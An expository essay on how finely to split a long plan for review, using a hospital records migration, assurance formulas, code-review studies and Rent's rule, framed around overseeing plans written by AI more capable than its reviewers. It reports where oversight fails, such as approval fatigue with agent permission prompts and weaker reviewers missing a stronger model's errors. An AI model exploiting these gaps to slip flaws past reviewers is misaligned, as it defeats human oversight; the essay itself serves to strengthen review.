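# Choosing how finely to split a long plan for review

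## Steps, reviewers and assurance

Plan review means checking a plan before anyone carries it out. One reader can keep track of a short plan but usually not one with dozens of actions, so organisations split long plans into pieces and ask for a verdict on each. The problem is harder in AI safety research, where the plan's author may be an AI system more capable than the people or programs checking it. In both cases, someone has to decide how large the pieces should be. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but they create more boundaries, and reviewers may never see a flaw that lies between two pieces.

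### A plan of 64 actions

Suppose a hospital is moving its patient records from an old computer system to a new one over a weekend. A planner who knows both systems better than any of the reviewers has written the move as T = 64 elementary actions, the smallest units that the plan names. Actions 13 to 16 export the medication lists, translate the old drug codes, convert the dose units and load the result. Action 22 locks the old system against new entries at midnight on Saturday. Action 43 points the laboratory's results feed at the new system at six on Sunday morning.

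A step is the piece of plan that goes before a reviewer for one verdict. It holds m elementary actions, and m is its granularity: fine means small m and many steps, coarse means large m and few. A boundary is the place where one step ends and another begins. The hospital could cut its plan in any of these ways:

| Split | Actions per step (m) | Boundaries | Actions 14 and 16 | Actions 22 and 43 |
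| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 steps | 1 | 63 | in different steps | in different steps |
| 16 steps | 4 | 15 | in the same step | in different steps |
| One block | 64 | 0 | in the same step | in the same step |

Now suppose the plan has some flaws. Action 15 converts micrograms to milligrams by dividing by 100 instead of 1,000. This is an internal flaw, one that anyone can see by reading a single step alone. The plan also locks the old system at midnight and switches the laboratory feed to the new one at six. Each step looks sound alone, but in the six hours between them, the old system does not accept test results and the new one does not yet receive them. This is a boundary flaw, one that exists only in the relation between steps.

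How the plan is split determines whether a flaw is a boundary flaw or an internal one. Suppose action 14 leaves a blank wherever an old drug code has no match, and action 16 loads only the rows that have a code. Together they delete drugs from patients' lists. This is a boundary flaw if the plan is split into 64 steps, but an internal one if it is split into 16, because a single reviewer then reads actions 13 to 16 together.

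Both gaps arise from a dependency, meaning that the soundness of one action rests on another. A dependency between actions in different steps is called a crossing dependency. Reviewers can guard against problems with crossing dependencies by using an interface statement, a written list of what a step needs from other steps and what it guarantees to them. For the step with action 22, the list would include "nothing writes to the old system after midnight".

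A reviewer can miss a flaw by approving it, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a sound step. The miss rate is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer approves. A common-mode miss is one that every available reviewer would make. For example, if they all believe that a milligram holds 100 micrograms, a second and third opinion on action 15 will not help.

### What approval is worth

Assurance is the probability that an approved plan contains no serious flaw. The share of steps approved is a poor guide to it. If reviewers pass 63 of the hospital's 64 steps, they have approved 98% of them, but the plan still fails under the usual rule that one rejected step stops the whole plan. If they pass all 64, the plan may be good, or the reviewers may approve whatever they see.

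To tell those cases apart one needs to know how often flawed plans get through and how likely the plan was to be flawed in the first place. Let p be the probability that the plan had no serious flaw before review, and q the probability that reviewers approve a plan that does have one. Leaving false alarms aside for the moment, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{assurance} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives this expression for a single answer that has to pass repeated checks. The same algebra applies to a plan with many steps, as long as q describes the whole review. If q is 0.3, the review stops 70% of flawed plans. With equally good reviewers, assurance is then 77% if half of all plans were flawless before review, 97% if nine in ten were, and 27% if only one in ten was.

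A more capable planner should write fewer flawed plans, but the flaws that remain are harder to see. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Their case studies suggest this is because a strong model carries an early mistake through consistently, while a weak model tends to contradict itself.

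In the formula, those figures make q 0.32 for the weak author and 0.83 for the strong one. If the weak author gets half its work right unaided, the strong one must get 72% right before review to reach the same assurance. These figures come from mathematics answers by models well behind today's best, so the exact numbers should not be applied to hospital plans. The direction of this difference held for nearly all the reviewing models and in all three subject areas tested, which is why the planner in the example is more capable than the reviewers.

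### Size, context and frequency

Writers use "granularity" for at least three different things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

One is the size of the piece judged, which m measures. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) uses a close equivalent in fact-checking. It defines the "atomicity" of a claim as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact scores 0 and a claim with four scores 2. If one action counted as one fact, the hospital's three splits would score 0, 2 and 6.

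Reviews also differ in how much of the surrounding plan the reviewer sees. A reviewer could judge action 22 alone, with actions 1 to 21, or with the whole plan. The step is one action long in each case, but only a reviewer who sees the whole plan could notice the laboratory feed.

Reviewers can do better with less context, though. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) compared reviewers who saw all the earlier steps of a mathematical solution with reviewers who saw only the earlier steps that the current one relies on. Showing only the relevant steps raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. Getting the right context seems to be what matters. In fact-checking, *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims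 helped on one dataset when each sub-claim came with its own matching evidence. This added about 0.06 to the F1 score, a combined measure of misses and false alarms that runs from 0 to 1. When each sub-claim came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the gain almost disappeared, and on another dataset splitting lowered the score by about 0.06. If a study changes both the size of the pieces and the evidence beside them, its results can't separate the two effects.

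The remaining sense is how often a check runs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, use g for the number of steps a model writes between calls to the checker, from one step up to an entire solution. In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a larger g instead means more frequent checks, from g = 0 for a single check at the end to g = 1 for a check after every step. That paper also assumes that finer checking is at least as accurate as coarser checking, but a hospital choosing a step size would want to find out whether this is true.

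Frequency also differs from size in that, in the method of Chen and colleagues, changing it changes the solution as well as its review. The checks take place during writing, and the checker's scores determine which draft continues. Extra checks can do harm. In a test of coding agents (AI systems that work on software tasks over many steps), *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that the share of tasks solved fell as a trained checker stepped in more often, to 67.16% when it checked every step.

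From here on, granularity means size. Where an experiment varied context or frequency, the text says so.

### Where the question comes from

Eric Drexler, in a note from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes separating the making of plans from their evaluation. In his "open agency", some models propose plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in increments. Drexler has in mind long plans, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He leaves open how much of a plan each critic should read at once. He does point out that critics could still be as capable as the planner when the work is divided this way, whereas the reviewers in the hospital example are less capable than the planner.

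*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), an earlier paper on overseeing AI by breaking up tasks, proposes a way to train systems on tasks too complex for a human to judge directly. In its example, a person choosing between two designs for a public transit system would give copies of an AI assistant questions about usefulness, cost and risk, then weigh up the answers. The assistants could break the questions down further, such as by splitting cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Each assistant considers one aspect of the whole design, whereas a reviewer in the hospital considers every aspect of one stretch of the plan. The experiments used toy problems with a hand-coded decomposition, so they don't show whether people can divide up real tasks this way.

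Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied that question with human participants. Its *Factored Cognition* asks whether people can solve hard problems through small, mostly context-free contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". To test this approach on review, Ought (2020) had experts write true and false claims about film reviews and back each claim with a small tree of sub-claims and quotations. Judges who had not read the film review each saw one step of the tree. A claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid, a rule Ought calls "weakest-link".

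Step-by-step supervision of reasoning developed alongside this work. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues for judging AI systems by the process they follow rather than by their results. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope, where engineers trusted the plan because they understood its modules and order of deployment. This approach works on long tasks only if people can break them into short tasks that make sense independently. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that, on competition mathematics, feedback on each step trained a model significantly better than feedback on the final answer.

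In later theoretical work, *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse checkers that judge each step given the ones before it, where a step could be booking a flight as part of a travel plan. They treat misses and false alarms separately because a system can build on a missed error, while a false alarm often requires only another attempt. They assume that a checker can tell whether each step is correct from the problem and the preceding steps alone. This is nearly true by definition for a mathematical proof. For the hospital, it depends on how much of the earlier plan the reviewer can take in, and a reviewer at action 22 has not yet seen action 43.

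### Do more steps mean more errors?

Many people's first worry about a plan in 64 steps is that it has so many chances of error. If each step is 99% likely to be right, all 64 are right with probability 0.99^64, or about 53%. The figure is 85% for 16 steps and 99% for a single block. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar effect in training, where accuracy dropped slightly with each extra level of decomposition because a correct answer at one level needed several correct answers at the level below.

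In their case, every sub-answer was new work that could contain a new mistake, but splitting a finished plan creates no new work. The hospital's 64 actions have the same flaws however they are grouped for reviewers. If each action is independently 99% likely to be sound, a step of four is about 96% likely to be sound, and the chance that all 16 such steps are sound is again 53%. The jump to 85% came from assuming that a step of four actions is as likely to be sound as a single action.

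Misses behave the same way, since a reviewer can miss a flaw only in a step that contains one. Suppose the plan's only flaw is the dose conversion in action 15, and a reviewer misses it 60% of the time in a block of 64 actions, 20% of the time in a step of four and 10% of the time when action 15 stands alone (the numbers are invented). The other 63 steps of the finest split add nothing to the 10%. With p at one half, assurance rises from 63% for the block to 83% for 16 steps and 91% for 64. A second flaw elsewhere would not support the intuition, because a flawed plan would then pass review only if reviewers missed both flaws. If smaller steps made the flaw no easier to spot, splitting would not change assurance.

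The 0.99^n arithmetic does apply to false alarms. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, a flawless plan in 64 steps gets through untouched only 53% of the time. That costs the hospital time and arguments, but hardly any assurance, because a flawed plan has to get past nearly as many false alarms as a sound one. For a plan with at most one flaw, a miss rate b and a false-alarm rate f per step, the number of steps cancels out:

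$$\text{assurance} = \frac{p\,(1-f)}{p\,(1-f) + (1-p)\,b}$$

With f at 1%, the 91% above barely moves.

By this argument, the hospital should always use 64 steps, and more if it can find a way to split the plan further. An intermediate step size can be best only if something gets worse as the number of boundaries grows. A likely weakness in the argument is its assumption that every flaw sits inside some step. The laboratory gap does not, so at m = 1 a reviewer who sees only action 22 will not find it, however carefully they check that action.

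Ought's film-review experiment gives reasons for both finer and coarser splitting. Under one setting of the approval threshold, judges approved a false claim in nine of the 49 trees. In eight of the nine, Ought partly blamed individual steps that were too complex, which is a reason to split more finely. In three of the nine, the evidence was ambiguous or figurative. For one false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, the judges saw quotations about "kids" and "brats". The review mentioned elsewhere that one of them had finished college, but the judges were not shown that part.

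## How a reviewer's errors change with the size of a step

The three invented miss rates in the dose-conversion example are values of b(m), the probability that a reviewer approves a step of m actions despite an internal flaw in it. If b(m) rises with m, reviewers catch more internal flaws when steps are smaller. Otherwise, there is little reason to split the plan, because splitting also creates boundaries between steps.

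Most of the evidence on how reviewers' errors change with the size of what they review comes from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes to a program before those changes take effect. Size there means lines or files of code, and there is no way to convert 200 lines into a number of plan actions. At best, the direction of the relationship and the reasons for it carry over to plans.

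### Why misses can rise at both ends

A reviewer has more to keep in mind when a step is longer, because any two of its actions may interact. A step of m actions contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 0 for a single action, 6 for four actions, 120 for 16 and 2,016 for the whole hospital plan. Only a few of those pairs matter, but the reviewer has to work out which ones.

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli compared working memory with review performance in an experiment with 50 software developers, 45 of whom took a memory test. Developers who could hold more items in mind were moderately better at finding defects that require combining several parts of the code, but memory made almost no difference for other defects. So the memory load of a long step probably hurts reviewers most when errors come from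 how actions interact, and less when a single line is wrong by itself.

Long steps can also get less attention per action. A reviewer who gives every step ten minutes has two and a half minutes for each action in a step of four, but only about nine seconds for each action in the block of 64.

When steps are very small, a reviewer may also be unable to see what an action is for. Suppose the planner had written action 15 as "divide the dose column by 100" and named the units only in action 13. A reviewer who sees only action 15 has no reason to object. The flaw is then strictly a boundary flaw, but an experiment that counts only missed flaws will show a higher miss rate for small steps.

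Each review also has a fixed overhead, because the reviewer first has to work out what they are looking at. *DeputyDev* (2025), a company's study of an AI review assistant, lists context switching as the largest fixed overhead in code review. Suppose orientation takes three minutes per step and the hospital can spare two hours in total. Reviewing the plan in one block leaves about 110 seconds for each action. Splitting it into 16 steps leaves a little over a minute, and 32 steps leaves about 22 seconds. With 64 steps, orientation alone would take more than three hours. Splitting therefore increases the attention each action gets when every step comes with its own review time, but reduces it when the total time is fixed.

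The remaining problem is habit. A reviewer who has approved 50 small steps in a row may stop reading the next one.

### Three shapes

These pressures could produce quite different curves. The table uses invented miss rates. It assumes that the plan has at most one flaw, that any flaw stays internal however the hospital splits the plan, and that p, the chance that the plan was sound before review, is one half. The first row is the dose-conversion example. "Errors per action" means missed flaws divided by the number of actions reviewed. It rises and falls with b(m), because regrouping a finished plan doesn't change how many flaws it has.

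| Errors per action as m grows | Miss rate at m = 1 | At m = 4 | At m = 64 | Assurance at m = 1, 4 and 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise | 10% | 20% | 60% | 91%, 83%, 63% |
| Stay flat | 20% | 20% | 20% | 83%, 83%, 83% |
| Fall | 40% | 30% | 20% | 71%, 77%, 83% |

If errors per action rise with m, the hospital should keep splitting until the harm from adding boundaries outweighs the benefit of smaller steps. If they stay flat, splitting doesn't help the reviewer catch flaws within a step. The hospital might still split the plan for convenience, for instance to share the work among several people, but not to make the review more reliable. If errors per action fall as m rises, the hospital should join steps together.

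The error curve could also fall and then rise as steps get larger, because a single action gives the reviewer too little information to judge and a long block gives too much to take in. Such a reviewer has a best step size even when the plan's steps don't depend on each other.

A reviewer's accuracy per verdict should fall as steps get larger, even if the reviewer misses the same share of flaws at every size, so a drop alone doesn't show that larger steps are harder to review. Suppose one action in 20 has a flaw and the reviewer always misses 20% of flaws. The reviewer then wrongly approves 1% of single actions and nearly 4% of four-action steps. But splitting the plan into four-action steps requires only a quarter as many verdicts, so about the same number of flaws get through.

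### Change size in code review

The best-known figures come from SmartBear, a code-review software vendor that analysed 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, all done with its own tool. The company's 2006 summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reports that the number of defects found per 1,000 lines dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear elsewhere puts the number at "almost zero after 400". It bases its advice to review at most 200 to 400 lines at a time on this result.

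SmartBear counted the defects reviewers found, without knowing how many there were to find. In the same study, when authors annotated their code before the review, reviewers found barely any defects. SmartBear read 300 of those reviews and concluded that the authors had already fixed the problems while annotating, so the low count meant clean code rather than careless reading. The low counts for long changes may likewise mean that those changes had fewer defects per line to begin with.

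Baum and colleagues dealt with this by planting the defects themselves. They put the same kind of mistake, two swapped arguments in a function call, into a small change that showed reviewers 31 lines and into a much larger one (the experiment's two large changes showed 233 and 490 lines). Reviewers were significantly more likely to catch it in the small change. Everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were fresh but had not yet seen the program. This is decent evidence that reviewers are more likely to miss a mistake as a change grows from tens of lines to hundreds, at least when the mistake involves two places in the code.

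Unlike the previous two studies, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) took one change and split it. Twenty-eight developers and students reviewed about 100 changed lines of a small game, with three planted defects. The lines mixed a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code. Half the participants reviewed everything as one change, and the other half reviewed the feature and the reorganisation separately.

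| Outcome, 14 reviewers per group | One combined change | Two separate changes | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |
| Median time to deal with a second defect | 222 seconds | 375 seconds | 0.17 |

Only the drop in false alarms was statistically significant. Splitting did not help reviewers find more defects, finish sooner or understand the purpose of the changes better. Reviewers missed 52% of the defects in the combined change and 60% in the split one, but chance could easily produce that gap with so few people. Di Biase and colleagues suspect that reviewers took longer over the second defect because they had to switch between changes, although that difference may also be due to chance.

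The result is compatible with Baum and colleagues' findings, since 100 lines is already short by Cisco's standards and halving the change may not have made it much easier to read. But it is evidence against the idea that splitting always helps. Only one of the 28 participants found the third defect, which makes it close to a common-mode miss, and splitting the change did not help reviewers find it.

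Attention also declines within a single review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 developers review a change of five files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. The odds of finding one defect, an unchecked boundary case, were 64% lower when its file came last. A reviewer with an even chance of finding it in the first file would have about a 26% chance in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect, a missing "break" statement. Reviewers also spent less time looking at the last file. The study is evidence about how attention declines during a review, but it doesn't measure b(m), because the change was the same size for everyone.

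The largest recent dataset suggests that reviewers' errors fall and then rise as changes get larger. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 code changes of two or more files in 182 software projects. In changes of two or three files, more than 60% of the files needed a bug fix the next time someone modified them. The figure was 35% for changes of ten files and above 59% for changes of 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read. Consistent with the explanation for large changes, each additional file in a change lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower those odds by about 60%.

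Ten files isn't necessarily the right size for anything, and Rahman and colleagues warn against reading it that way. They counted a file as buggy if the message on its next change contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail". This made 57% of all the files buggy, which probably reflects how programmers write messages more than how many defects reviewers missed. The overall link between size and later fixes was weak. Nobody assigned the sizes either, so a change of two files may be small because it patches code that keeps breaking. The next fix would then have little to do with how well anyone reviewed this one.

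Developers mostly complain about large steps. In a survey of 203 users of coding agents (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*), 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes by an agent, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write.

### Approving one action at a time

The same programmers also review at the opposite extreme, m = 1, dozens or hundreds of times a day. A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, and the user approves or rejects that one action.

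Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of whole plans. These figures don't measure how often users miss a problem. Most single commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be correct, and a user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

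In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Anthropic also does not report whether it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared, so the people who saw it after 50 requests may have been those who clicked faster. Even so, 17% at the start of a session is a poor result for the smallest possible step.

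The decline over a session matters for the hospital because the number of verdicts grows as m shrinks. One reviewer judging 64 single actions would give 14 verdicts after the fiftieth, while a reviewer judging 16 steps of four would never reach fifty. Finer steps also make rejection rarer. If the plan has one flaw, the right verdict is "approve" for 63 of 64 single actions, 15 of 16 steps of four, or three of four steps of 16. The hospital could shorten each session by dividing the single actions among four reviewers, but each would still have almost nothing to reject.

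Developers who review finished code carefully don't seem to read one-line requests much more carefully than others do. Wu and colleagues asked the developers in their survey about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files with passwords in them, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but the comparison is useful because the same people answered both questions.

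Habit is only part of the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 user reports about agents and file handling partly to user review. In 80 of these, the users had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which a reviewer cannot see however carefully they read the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than from growing trust in the agent. A hospital whose reviewers approve 60 steps in a row should therefore not take that as a sign that the plan is good.

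### A curve for each reviewer

The effect of a step's difficulty on a reviewer's errors can easily be mistaken for an effect of its size. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check single actions by a simulated household robot. The model read what an action was supposed to achieve, such as picking up a pear, and judged whether an image taken afterwards matched. It was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%), where the action had failed and left the room unchanged. It was right in only 44 of 68 hard cases (65%), where the action had gone through and the model had to interpret what was different.

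Zhu and colleagues varied the difficulty of their cases but kept the size fixed at one action (m = 1). They also tested judgments about what had already happened, whereas a plan reviewer has to judge what would happen. Their result still shows how much the error rate can change when size does not. The model was right on 82% of the 300 cases, but it would have scored about 70% if 68 had been easy and 232 hard. If a hospital tested its reviewers on short steps from the easy parts of the plan and long steps from the hard parts, it would therefore see errors rise with step size even if size had no effect.

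Reviewers in the Cisco data read at widely varying speeds, even when the authors, files and review size were similar. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Bosu and colleagues, who found that the share of useful comments rises over a reviewer's first year and falls as a change touches more files.

People and programs can differ even more. Anthropic's testers approved most of a set of dangerous commands, while its automated check blocked 89% of them. A long run of small steps was associated with a drop of more than two-thirds in the share the testers caught, but the automated check's rate did not drop as sessions went on. Language models also differ from one another in how well they handle long inputs and in what size of claim they judge best.

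The curve also depends on whose work is under review. Zhou and colleagues found that the same reviewer can miss far more of a strong author's mistakes than of a weak author's. So the hospital can't take its step size from Cisco, or from its own experience with a less capable planner. It has to measure b(m) with the reviewers it will actually use, on plans like the ones they will see, for example by planting known flaws. The kinds of flaw and their difficulty should stay the same across step sizes. Each test should also run as long as a real review, because a reviewer may judge the first ten single actions much more accurately than the last ten.

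## How dependencies between steps multiply as steps shrink

Even a perfect measurement of b(m) doesn't account for flaws that no single step contains. Suppose action 30 deletes the old system's backups once the copying finishes, to free up storage, and action 58 has staff restore the old system from backup if the new one fails its tests on Sunday afternoon. A reviewer who sees only action 30 will probably approve it, because deleting spare copies after a move is routine, and one who sees only action 58 may even find it reassuring. Together, the two actions leave the hospital unable to restore the old system if the tests fail.

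Larger steps don't help much here. Actions 30 and 58 are in different steps at both m = 4 and m = 16, and even cutting the plan in half separates them.

### Four kinds of boundary flaw

The deleted backups are a broken assumption, but steps can also fail to fit together in other ways.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Why each step passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken assumption | Action 30 deletes the backups that action 58 needs | Deleting and restoring are both routine |
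| Mismatched format or unit | One action exports appointment dates with the day first and a later one reads them with the month first, so 3 April becomes 4 March | Both formats are common |
| Competition for a resource | Two actions copy X-rays and scanned letters at the same hour, and each needs 60% of the network | Either copy would fit by itself |
| Small effects that add up | Eight actions each take the records offline for five minutes, and the wards can cope with 30 minutes in total | Five minutes is harmless |

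A reviewer who reads both steps involved in a broken assumption or a format mismatch has a fair chance of noticing it. The network clash is easier to miss because neither copy uses the other's output, so a planner listing what each step needs might not connect them. The outages are even harder to catch, because no two of them cause a problem, nor do any six, and someone has to add up all eight. Counting dependencies between pairs of actions, as the rest of this section mostly does, therefore understates how much the steps depend on each other.

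The nearest thing to a measurement of boundary flaws comes from mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues define an "accumulation error" as a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a faulty earlier step. When given all the earlier text in wrong solutions to school-level problems, GPT-4o correctly labelled only 13% of these errors and Llama 3.1 70B only 12%. When the models first identified which earlier steps each step relied on, they correctly labelled 45% and 58%, respectively.

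That looks like a large gain in spotting flaws between steps, but much of it may come from how the second method labels steps. The model judged each step, and a program then followed the links and marked every sound step that rested on a bad one. An accumulation error also starts with a flaw inside an earlier step, which a reviewer of that step could have caught. Neither action 30 nor action 58 has such a flaw. For the hospital, the result is better evidence that a map of dependencies shows which approvals to reopen after a rejection than that it helps reviewers spot flaws between steps.

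### Counting the crossings

The plan has the same dependencies however the hospital splits it. As steps shrink, more of those dependencies cross a boundary between steps, until all of them do at m = 1. Most crossings will be fine, but any of them could have a boundary flaw.

How fast the number of dependencies between steps grows depends on how the plan's actions rely on one another. In a chain, each action relies only on the one before it, so N steps have N − 1 dependencies between them. That makes 63 for 64 steps, 15 for 16 and 3 for 4.

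Now suppose instead that every action depends on every other. The plan then has T(T − 1)/2 dependencies, counting each pair once. Each step keeps m(m − 1)/2 of them inside, and there are T/m steps, which leaves

$$\frac{T(T-1)}{2} - \frac{T}{m}\cdot\frac{m(m-1)}{2} = \frac{T(T-m)}{2}$$

crossings. For T = 64 that is 2,016 at m = 1, 1,920 at m = 4 and 1,536 at m = 16. Joining single actions into fours removes about three-quarters of the crossings in the chain but less than 5% of them here. Coarser steps keep dependencies together only if most dependencies run between neighbours.

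Real plans presumably fall somewhere in between, and circuit designers have a formula for the in-between case. In the 1960s E. F. Rent of IBM noticed a regularity in how many connections lead out of a block of circuitry. Landman and Russo (1971), in *On a Pin Versus Block Relationship For Partitions of Logic Graphs*, tested it by having a computer program partition four logic designs of 500 to 13,000 circuits. They found that a block of m elements has on average about

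$$t\,m^{p}$$

outside connections, where t is the average number of connections of a single element and p lay between 0.57 and 0.75. Engineers call this Rent's rule. Because p is below 1, a block with twice as many elements has fewer than twice as many outside connections.

To get the total for a whole plan, multiply by the number of steps, T/m, and halve the result, since each crossing dependency has an end in two different steps:

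$$\text{crossings} \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{m}\cdot t\,m^{p} = \frac{T\,t}{2}\,m^{\,p-1}$$

If each action has three dependencies (t = 3) and p = 0.6, the hospital's plan has 96 crossings at m = 1, about 55 at m = 4 and about 32 at m = 16. Each doubling of the step size removes 24% of the crossings. It would remove half if p were 0, roughly as in the chain, and none if p were 1.

The formula gives too many crossings when there are only a few steps. For a single step of 64 actions it gives 18, even though there is no other step to connect to. Landman and Russo found that circuits divided into one to five blocks also had fewer connections than the formula gives. Steps of 16 divide the hospital's plan into four, so the formula's estimate of 32 is probably too high.

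| Pattern of dependencies | Total, m = 1 | Total, m = 4 | Total, m = 16 | Per step, m = 1 | Per step, m = 4 | Per step, m = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 63 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rent's rule (t = 3, p = 0.6) | 96 | 55 | 32 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Every pair | 2,016 | 1,920 | 1,536 | 63 | 240 | 768 |

In the table, as steps shrink, the whole plan has more crossings but each step has fewer (in the chain, each step still has two, except the steps at either end). This can make fine splitting feel safer than it is. Someone reviewing only action 30 has to consider three links to the rest of the plan, while someone reviewing actions 17 to 32 has to consider 16. But across the whole plan, reviewers have to get 192 ends of links right if they review the 64 actions singly, and about 64 if they review them in four groups of 16.

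### Evidence from software

The value p = 0.6 describes computer circuits, whose designers try hard to keep wires short. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for project plans. Some evidence comes from software, which is closer to a plan in that its instructions run in order.

Greenfield (2010), in *Communication Locality in Computation*, recorded two million instructions from each of a range of programs and cut them into stretches in the order they ran, as the hospital would cut its plan. The exponent was below 0.1 for an audio encoder, which works almost like a chain, around 0.5 for a typesetting program, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for a program that computes Fourier transforms, though the points for the Fourier program didn't fall on a straight line. Greenfield concludes that the rule is useful for many programs but not universal.

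One of the programs, an MP3 encoder, had an exponent of 0.62 to 0.70 in the first three-eighths of the recording and at most 0.12 in the rest. A hospital plan could easily be uneven in the same way, with days of orderly copying followed by a switchover in which the steps all affect one another. An average p for the whole plan would then understate the crossings in the switchover, where a flaw would do the most harm.

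Cutting a design badly also raises the exponent. In *On the Intrinsic Rent Parameter and Spectra-Based Partitioning Methodologies*, Hagen, Kahng and colleagues partitioned the same circuits by several methods. Dividing them at random gave exponents of 0.88 to 0.94, close to the theoretical value of 1. For one circuit of 752 cells, a standard method lowered the exponent to 0.74 and the best method lowered it to 0.20, though the best method could produce pieces of very unequal size. The figure of 55 crossings at m = 4 therefore depends on the hospital choosing its boundaries with some care.

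The hospital could estimate p for its own plan. *Evolution of semantic networks in biomedical texts* (2018), which applies the rule to networks drawn from scientific manuscripts, describes the usual procedure. A program cuts the network into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, then plots outside connections against block size on logarithmic axes, and p is the slope. But Greenfield points out that in a small system, uniform traffic between all the parts also looks like a power law, with an exponent of about 0.8 for 32 processors. The same arithmetic gives about 0.8 for a 64-action plan in which every action depends on every other. An estimate of 0.8 could therefore mean that larger steps help somewhat or that they hardly help at all.

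*Rent's rule and parallel programs* (2008) reports a power law in the traffic between processors running parallel programs, but Greenfield considers some of its conclusions premature because they were not tested against alternatives such as uniform traffic. When Greenfield tested 24 parallel programs on 32 simulated processors, Rent's rule was unlikely to hold for four, and traffic was close to uniform in four more.

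Averages also don't show hubs, which are actions that many others rely on. *Evolution of a Modular Software Network* (2011) reports that software packages in the Debian operating system depend mostly on others in their own module and only a little on packages elsewhere, which is the favourable pattern for splitting. But the number of packages relying on a given package follows a power law, so a few packages support a very large number of others. If action 5 in the hospital's plan assigns new patient numbers, nearly every later action relies on it, and no choice of m will keep those dependencies inside one step. Greenfield found a hub in a program that converts colour images to black and white, where every pixel used the same lookup table. The suggested remedy was to give each part of the program its own copy. The hospital could likewise tell every reviewer how the new patient numbers work.

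For a plan this small, counting the dependencies directly would be more useful than estimating p, but someone has to know what the dependencies are to count them.

### Splitting also reveals dependencies

Engineers often record dependencies in a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each part of a system and a mark wherever one part depends on another. The hospital could draw one with four rows, one for each step of 16 actions, or with 64 rows, one for each action.

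The two tables would make the same plan look very different. Four steps form only six pairs, and 32 crossings could easily put a mark in all six, so the plan would look completely entangled. The 64 actions form 2,016 pairs, and 96 dependencies would mark fewer than 5% of them, so the plan would look nearly modular. Chiriac and colleagues (2011) found that the same engineering system can appear more or less modular depending on the level of detail. Citing that work, *Aggregation of Multiple Level DSMs* calls it uncertain how the level of detail affects the conclusions that engineers draw from these tables. *Model granularity in engineering design* adds that modellers often assume they will find a suitable level without checking how sensitive their results are to it.

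The finer table also makes people check more pairs of actions. In the four-step table, the step with action 30 and the step with action 58 probably already have a mark between them because both use patient numbers, so nobody has a reason to look for another connection. In the 64-row table, the cell for actions 30 and 58 is empty until someone considers backups and rollback together. Writing the plan out in small pieces can therefore reveal dependencies, even though reviewing it in small pieces separates the actions that depend on each other. The hospital can map dependencies between single actions and then review the plan in steps of four or 16 actions.

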